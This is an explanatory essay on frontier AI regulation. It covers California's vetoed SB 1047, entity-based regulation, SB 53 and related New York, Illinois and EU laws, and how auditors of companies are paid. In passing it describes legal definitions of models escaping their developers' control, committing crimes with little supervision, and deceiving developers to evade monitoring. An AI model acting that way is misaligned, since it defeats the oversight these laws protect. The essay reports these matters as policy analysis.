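A government may also want the most dangerous systems for itself. The bill California's legislature passed in 2024 exempted companies from any duty that strictly conflicted with a federal contract, so a company working for the Pentagon might have avoided some of the bill's requirements.

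But a state does not need special regulation to take control of a technology. When the US government seized George Davida's encryption work in the 1970s, it used powers it already had, and with Project Maven it paid for the AI it wanted. Andreessen wanted the United States to beat China in AI, which would be unlikely to weaken the American state. Requiring companies to publish test results also gives officials far less power than requiring a licence that officials can refuse. If the state stays out altogether, a handful of unelected executives gain control. Readers who fear control by either the state or executives will want rules that limit officials as well as companies.

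### The benefits that never arrive

The harm a regulator does by preventing something useful is harder to see than the harm it does by approving something dangerous, because nobody knows what they have missed. In his manifesto, Andreessen claimed that slowing AI down will cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder", but he did not estimate how many.

Economists have tried to measure the loss in other industries. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which came into force in 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

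The apps that left had accounted for only about 3.3% of all usage. The researchers were more concerned about apps that developers never launched. For every 1,000 apps that developers would have released without the law, they released 528. About 50 of the 1,000 would have passed 100,000 installations within a year. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, they would have kept all 50. If success were random, about 26 would have remained. The study's estimates imply about 30, so most of the lost successes were apps whose value nobody could have foreseen. The researchers calculated that, in the long run, users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. They did not offset this loss by the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

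Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested Google's own removals as another explanation for the disappearances. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. Google's removals could also explain why, as Janßen and colleagues had noted, apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as other apps.

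The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the number also halved in Apple's store. Still, the researchers had no unaffected group to compare with. Developers in Israel, India and Japan withdrew apps at similar rates to Europeans, which could mean that the law had worldwide effects or that something else caused the withdrawals. A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

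Little of this carries over directly to a handful of very large AI developers. The GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as to Google, and much of the cost of complying does not depend on how many users an app has. If compliance costs $20,000, someone whose app earns $5,000 will give up. For a company spending $100 million to train a model, a $5 million compliance bill adds only 5%. A law that covered only companies spending more than that on training would not have applied to OpenAI in its early years, when few people could have predicted its success.

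Two parts of the finding do apply to advanced AI. Small companies build products on models that large developers publish, so they would suffer if a law made the large developers stop publishing. Users can usually find substitutes when thousands of apps disappear, but everyone would have to wait if all five leading developers had to delay a useful model by three months. Such a delay is worth accepting if it prevents enough harm. In his charge of murder, Andreessen counts the people whom a delayed model might have saved but leaves out anyone a rushed one might kill.

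### Which objections a better rule could meet

Anyone who believes in an absolute right to build and publish will oppose every rule that can stop a release, however well designed. Few people go that far, and Thierer did not. The danger of regulatory capture is also some reason to oppose any special rule, because even a modest law gives companies something to lobby over, and a later legislature can expand it. Every rule also delays some products or leads companies to abandon them. That loss is a reason to demand good evidence of harm before regulating, but it doesn't always outweigh the harm.

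The other objections are to particular kinds of rule. Hayek's argument applies to officials who dictate how engineers should work, and the fear of state control applies mostly to officials who can refuse permission. The app study counts against imposing the same costs on hobbyists and giant companies. Someone who takes these objections seriously but still wants regulation should look for a law that covers only companies able to afford it, and that specifies the harm they must prevent but lets them choose how. The law should define exactly when officials may intervene and let a court overrule them. It should also bar people with a financial stake in the industry from taking part in the decisions, and require regular review.

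These requirements can conflict. A law that exempts small companies will miss a small company with a dangerous model, and one that lets engineers choose the method will be vague, so companies will object that they cannot tell whether they are obeying it.

### California's bill

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and the state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations and cost more than $100 million. An Nvidia H100 chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 chips would take almost four months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), estimated that the computing threshold was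 roughly ten times what any existing model had reached.

The bill counted the total computation used in training, which closed the gap in Hibbard's limit on a computer's speed. A state agency would revise the computing threshold every year from 2027. Apart from inflation adjustments, only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass deaths from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass deaths or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from certain crimes that an AI committed with little human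 supervision; or comparably grave harm. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and let employees take their concerns to the state.

The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", but not to obtain a licence. Negligence law already required such care, but the bill also let the state's attorney general ask a court to stop a violation before anyone had been hurt. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first offence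 and $30 million for a repeat. Courts could also disregard a company's legal structure if its owners had arranged it unreasonably to avoid liability, which would have weakened the protection of limited liability.

### Objections and amendments

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unattractive to developers, ThePrint reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), in a letter to the governor, called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. But those efforts were largely voluntary commitments and an executive order that the next president revoked on his first day in office.

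The California Chamber of Commerce found a mistake in an early version of the bill. That version exempted developers who could show that their model would have no hazardous capabilities, but they had to show this before training the model, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption in June, so every developer above the threshold had to comply.

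The legislature amended the bill again in August, after more complaints from companies and researchers. Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* reports that many critics doubted whether the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office, would have the expertise to regulate a fast-moving technology.

| | Earlier versions | Version the legislature passed |
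|---|---|---|
| What a developer owed | "Reasonable assurance" that its models posed no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Who oversaw the rules | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board to approve its regulations |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, which is a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Retraining someone else's model | Covered above a computing threshold | Covered only if it also cost more than $10 million |
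| Safety plans | Sent to the Division | Published, with sensitive parts removed |
| Outside audits | Optional | Required every year from 2026 |

Most of these amendments brought the bill closer to what its opponents had asked for. To guard against capture, the bill also barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation even before the August changes. Some of the remaining critics were not companies. A letter on the website of the House Science Committee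 Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but still found "substantial problems" with the way the bill worked.

The legislature never fully solved the problem of open models. The sponsors said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that companies could still publish a model's weights after testing it. But the Assembly committee had pointed out that once the weights are public, other people can easily change the model. By its estimate, a model trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) may start to behave differently after further training on only 200,000. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of every modified version. The bill's standard of "reasonable care" was milder than a guarantee, but developers still had to explain how their tests allowed for later changes. A cautious company might have decided not to publish at all, the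 loss that defenders of a right to publish had predicted.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored how people would use a model, such as whether it would handle sensitive data or make critical decisions. The bill instead applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted a rule that was based on evidence about what AI systems can do and that could keep up with the technology.

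Newsom was right that cost is a crude measure of danger. The Assembly committee had admitted that models above the threshold might be harmless. But the threshold existed to protect small companies, and a law without it would have put duties on many more of them. Newsom's alternative, looking at how people use a model, works well for something like a hiring tool but less well for the harms in the bill, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon could ask a general chatbot that its developer released for harmless purposes. The bill did provide for yearly updates, though not to the $100 million minimum.

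Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that the state might have to act without Congress. He used two of the five arguments for freedom, but against this bill rather than special governance in general. His demand for evidence and adaptability resembles Hayek's argument about knowledge, and he warned against holding back innovation in a state that was home, by his count, to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. He did not mention the other three arguments, which concern a right to publish, the danger of capture and the power of the state.

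The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom had rejected the bill for covering too little, and thought heavy lobbying and political calculation were a more likely explanation. A governor's private motives are hard to check, and Newsom's stated reasons were at least arguable. But if lobbying did decide the matter, the veto fits Stigler's account of how a few companies with a great deal at stake prevail over a large public with little reason to follow a bill, although here the companies were trying to prevent regulation rather than obtain it.

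## 2025 to 2026: Laws aimed at the company itself

Governor Newsom had complained that Senate Bill 1047 singled out AI models by their size and cost. One answer was entity-based regulation, in which a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research, decides whether the rules apply. Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) as a way to regulate a few large companies and leave smaller ones alone. Ball, who co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House science office in 2025, came from the side that distrusts regulation. He had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, the free-market institute where Adam Thierer made his case for permissionless innovation.

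### Why models and uses make poor targets

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often relies on rough proxies, but they think SB 1047's proxy for danger, 10^26 training operations, is getting worse. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a question before answering it. Such a model does better on many tasks if it has more computing power while it thinks, which a count of training operations does not include. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, even though its training almost certainly fell short of the threshold.

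Over time, the threshold would also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, companies far behind the leaders will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and a regulator with few experts will have to divide their time among more companies.

Counting operations also leaves room for dispute. Suppose a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.4 × 10^26 to have an older model write some of the training text. The law applies only if the writing counts as training, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26. Two states with the same threshold could decide this differently. Policy researchers Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, and Timothy Fist warned in 2023 that companies would count operations in ways that kept them under a threshold. They compared this to bank customers who split a large payment into smaller ones because banks must report transactions above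 $10,000.

A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability. But researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Developers would also have a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

Some dangers have little to do with the features of any one model. A spy might steal a new training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has a highly capable AI agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge.

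Newsom had wanted legislators to pay more attention to how people use AI. In response, Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's software selects who sees the ad. Rules about use also put the burden on people who can do little about the deepest problems. A hospital, for example, probably can't find out whether a model it buys has learned to deceive its users.

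HB 1709 was unusually broad, and a narrower rule, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes, can avoid these defects. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules about use may be necessary. Their argument is strongest against relying on such rules to prevent dangers that arise during training.

### Regulating developers like banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. Drug regulators approve each product, because what a company does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A bank's products can quickly become risky if the bank starts managing itself badly, so American law bases many requirements on the bank's size. Hundreds of millions of people may use an AI system while its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it.

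As an example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers. A startup with a new idea would be exempt, which answers much of the objection that regulation burdens small firms most. The regulator could also examine a company's security, staff vetting and internal use of AI without having to link each problem to a particular model. The company could report at regular intervals on everything it runs, so no one would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

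Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two ways a company might evade the rules. It might divide $1.25 billion of research among five subsidiaries, each spending $250 million. They reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a trick would be obvious in so small an industry. More subtly, a company might record research as product development. They see a similar danger in counting operations, though accountants have much more practice at checking spending.

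The other, more serious weakness is that if dangerous abilities spread, a company that spends far less than $1 billion may be able to build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Such a company would also be less able to pay for the damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer". They recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and warn that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. They think the largest developers would still need their own rules even if dangerous abilities spread.

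Their proposal leaves open what those rules should require, which could range from publishing information to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

### California starts with disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise the state. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their models and safety practices, outsiders would check the claims, and the law would protect whistle-blowers. It also recommended a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

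Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence. Bommasani and colleagues replied that evidence includes simulations, tests and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. They also favoured policies that would produce more evidence. King and Lenox's study of chemical companies supports this approach because it relied on compulsory disclosures. Bommasani's group considered thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised the state to be ready to change both the measure used and the cutoff number.

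The legislature cited the group's work in Senate Bill 53. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. New York and Illinois then adopted laws with much the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate throughout the country.

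### What the laws require

California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), combined a threshold for models with one for companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small Google subsidiary that trained such a model would therefore count as large. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a mixed law of roughly this kind could be a sensible intermediate step.

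The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

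A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including which abilities would be dangerous, how the company will reduce the risk, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it controls its internal use of AI. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the changes. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

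Smaller frontier developers have to publish much less, mainly a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and avoid making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

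| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million of revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | A report on each new model; large developers also publish a framework | Same | Same, plus a summary of a yearly outside audit of large developers | A summary of the training data |
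| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Whistle-blowers | Protects staff who work on serious risks | No section of its own | Protects employees who raise safety concerns | Relies on the EU's general whistle-blower law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
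| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Their definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

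The states exempt the incident reports from their open-records laws, so the public will not see them. California's emergency office will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. Companies may also black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish.

California forbids developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and everyone else must rely on the state's general whistle-blower law. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it on what it has done about their complaints. These rules give safety staff more than most companies granted in response to the 2024 open letter from AI company employees.

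The amended New York law puts a new office in charge, inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers (New York State Senate, 2026). A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. If the company is private, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Large developers also pay a share of the office's costs. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives no grounds for refusing a company that files and pays. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

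The Illinois General Assembly delayed the framework requirement until 2028 in the final version of its act, but the whistle-blower rules begin in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies yearly independent audits as the main requirement the act adds beyond those in the other states' laws. Latham & Watkins report that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

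The EU requires more of companies whose models pose systemic risk. They must test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when a model crosses the threshold. The Commission can demand access to a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign it, and Meta refused.

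### A company just below the line

A hypothetical company has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and had $400 million in revenue last year. It has no affiliates and offers the model in all three states and the EU. It is a frontier developer because its training used three times the American threshold, but its revenue is too low for it to be a large frontier developer.

In California the company must publish basic facts about its model, avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk and report serious incidents within 15 days. It may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities. But it does not have to adopt a safety framework, set up an anonymous reporting channel or send the state summaries of internal risks. The attorney general cannot seek SB 53's civil penalty if the company fails to publish or report, because that penalty applies only to large developers. Employees can still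 sue over retaliation.

New York will require the same basic report and honest statements from January 2027, but incident reports will be due within 72 hours. The company will not have to register or pay a share of the office's costs, and New York's penalties also apply only to large developers. Illinois's definitions lead to much the same result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, requires every frontier developer to provide a basic report and report incidents within 72 hours, but requires frameworks and audits only from large developers.

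An American company of this size has far more duties under EU law than under California law. The EU has no revenue threshold for these duties, and the company's training used 30 times the computing power at which the stricter ones begin. The company must therefore test its model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could fine it up to €15 million, because the maximum is the greater of that amount and 3% of revenue, which here is $12 million.

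The states' revenue test also works with a delay. If the company earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027, California will not treat it as large until January 2028. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a year on research but sold nothing might never count as large, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it at once. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need another law. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, preferring definitions that outsiders can verify.

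### Enforcement so far

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. A representative of California's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

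These statements show a difficulty with enforcing a company's own promises, since the company that must follow the framework also chooses its wording. They do not settle whether OpenAI broke the law. By the summer of 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. New York and Illinois could not enforce their laws before January 2027, and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models before 2 August 2026.

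The American penalties are also small. Suppose a company with $20 billion of revenue would have to delay a model for a month to follow its framework, losing $50 million in sales. If it ignored the framework and paid California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, it would still save $49 million. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. A company may still obey a law with small fines because it fears a scandal or a lawsuit, but it already had those reasons to keep voluntary commitments.

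### Whether a published plan has to be a good one

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". In his view, the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice, follow it and be honest about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes the same criticism of all three state laws. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) states that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks.

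A company that promises five demanding tests and carries out only four has violated its framework, while a company that promises one easy test and carries it out has not. A lawyer at a cautious company might therefore advise it to promise less. California's list of ten subjects limits this problem because a company must address every subject, but it can still describe a weak approach to each.

ARI is right about the state laws but overlooks Europe, where companies must reduce systemic risks and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. SB 53 also leaves American negligence law in place, so an injured person's lawyer could cite a competitor's published framework as evidence that the defendant took too little care.

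ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes closing the gap by having a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework. The regulator would draw on companies' existing practices, the government's technical analysis and independent research, and would revise the standards periodically. The rules would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Officials could stop a dangerous activity in an emergency, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

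The reply to ARI is that standards adopted too early would lock the wrong practices into law. In 2023 Toner and Fist thought it was too early to require particular tests for dangerous abilities, because experts had not agreed on which tests to use. They preferred to make companies report the tests they were running and to turn the best of these into requirements over time. Hibbard's draft law is an example of what worried them, because it would have made compulsory a goal that he soon replaced.

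This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Developers have since published frameworks and test results for regulators to compare, and ARI's standards would start from that record. But in 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan still considered it unsettled what the dangerous properties are and how to measure them. ARI would also forbid the regulator to remove a category of risk or to let safety margins fall below a level it had already set. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if science advanced, but only after showing that the public would be no less safe. That is hard to show without reliable tests, so a mistaken standard could survive for years.

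A regulator could require every company to state in advance which test result would make it stop a release, and could reject an answer too vague for an outsider to check. This rule would not depend on a particular test, so it could survive a change in testing methods. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but it gives no official the power to reject the description. New York's office can demand more information. From 2028, it will also recommend changes to the law in a yearly report, so it could propose that power to the legislature.

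## 2019 to 2026: Who checks the companies, and who pays the checker

A law that makes a company follow its own safety plan is useful only if someone can check whether it does. A government agency could do this, but it would need scarce experts, and many people who distrust large companies also distrust large agencies. Private auditors offer a way around these problems, and regulators and buyers already rely on them to check company accounts, food safety, timber and carbon credits.

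In these markets the company under inspection normally chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose that client and deter others. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose. Duflo and her colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

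### An experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat is a fast-growing industrial state in India with some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court decided that government inspections were failing. The court ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to commission a yearly audit and send it to the state's pollution control board.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the average price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports were worthless and barely looked at them. This happened despite seemingly strict rules, under which an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

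With the board's help, the researchers studied all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
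- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

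Near the end, the college staff also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of soot and dust readings as above the legal limit, but the repeat checks found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

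The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at plants that had not hired it, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from recruiting better people. But auditors under the new system still placed 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

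About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to about 0.11, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

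Plants had reason to care what the auditors reported. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest reports would probably have achieved much less if the board had lacked the power or the will to act on them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If the plant still chose its auditor, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat checks. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

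Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested sending more government inspectors. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to their funder, describes roughly doubling inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the result gives a legislature reason to look at how checkers are paid before paying for more checks.

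AI auditors would have a harder job than these engineers, who had an agreed way to measure soot and an agreed limit. Two competent teams testing a model for dangerous knowledge may get different results because they used different questions, and a bonus for matching the other team would punish honest disagreement. But repeating a test with the same questions would still expose an auditor who had invented a result or skipped the test, which was the main fault in Gujarat.

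### When Boeing's staff certified Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than officials do, and the FAA could not easily afford to replace them. But they work in the manufacturer's offices, and the manufacturer pays their salaries.

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led new flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. In September 2020 an inquiry by the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about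 this test, but the FAA did not hear of it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing had commercial reasons to play down the software. The committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, so regulators paid by the government are not necessarily independent either.

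In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does this work, but the manufacturer still pays them, so the law only partly corrects one fault. Gujarat's system went further, because a plant could neither choose its auditor nor set the auditor's pay, and someone else repeated some of the audits.

### Private regulators with a government licence

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, an idea Hadfield (2026) describes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. The government would set a required result, for example that an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits, and each would devise its own tests and rules for reaching that result.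 Every AI company covered by the law would have to sign up with one regulator, follow its rules and pay its fees, but could switch to another. The government would check whether each regulator's methods achieved the result, and could suspend or revoke its licence if they did not.

Hadfield argues that elected governments, rather than AI companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable, but that governments lack the knowledge to turn that decision into technical rules. Much of the science of testing AI does not exist yet. She expects a market for private regulators, unlike a government budget, to attract the money and talent to develop it.

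The United States already has something similar for stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. A government agency supervises it and must approve its rules. But the Authority has no competitors, and some critics think it has come to behave like a government agency.

Competition is also the plan's main danger, because a company may choose whichever regulator is least demanding. Hadfield replies that the risk of losing its licence, and with it every customer, would limit how lenient a regulator could be. Its competitors would also have a reason to tell the government if it misrepresented the risks. She claims only that private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones, and she accepts that everything depends on the government's ability to supervise the regulators.

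That supervision would be easier for some harms than for others. A government can count accidents involving self-driving cars every month and soon learn which regulator has lower standards. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the companies under a lax regulator have a 1% chance each year of causing one, and those under a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, there is a 90% chance that the companies under the lax regulator will not have caused a catastrophe. Companies would have moved to that regulator because it was cheaper, and officials who looked only at results would have no reason to revoke its licence.

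The old system in Gujarat also let companies choose and pay their checkers, and threatened dishonest checkers with losing their certificates. The threat did not work because nobody repeated the readings. A regulatory market could fix this if the government repeated a random share of each regulator's tests instead of waiting for an accident. Hadfield would let the government demand whatever data it needs from the regulators. She also proposes a separate register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained each model, what tests they ran and which risks they know about. That would give officials some information that had not passed through a private regulator.

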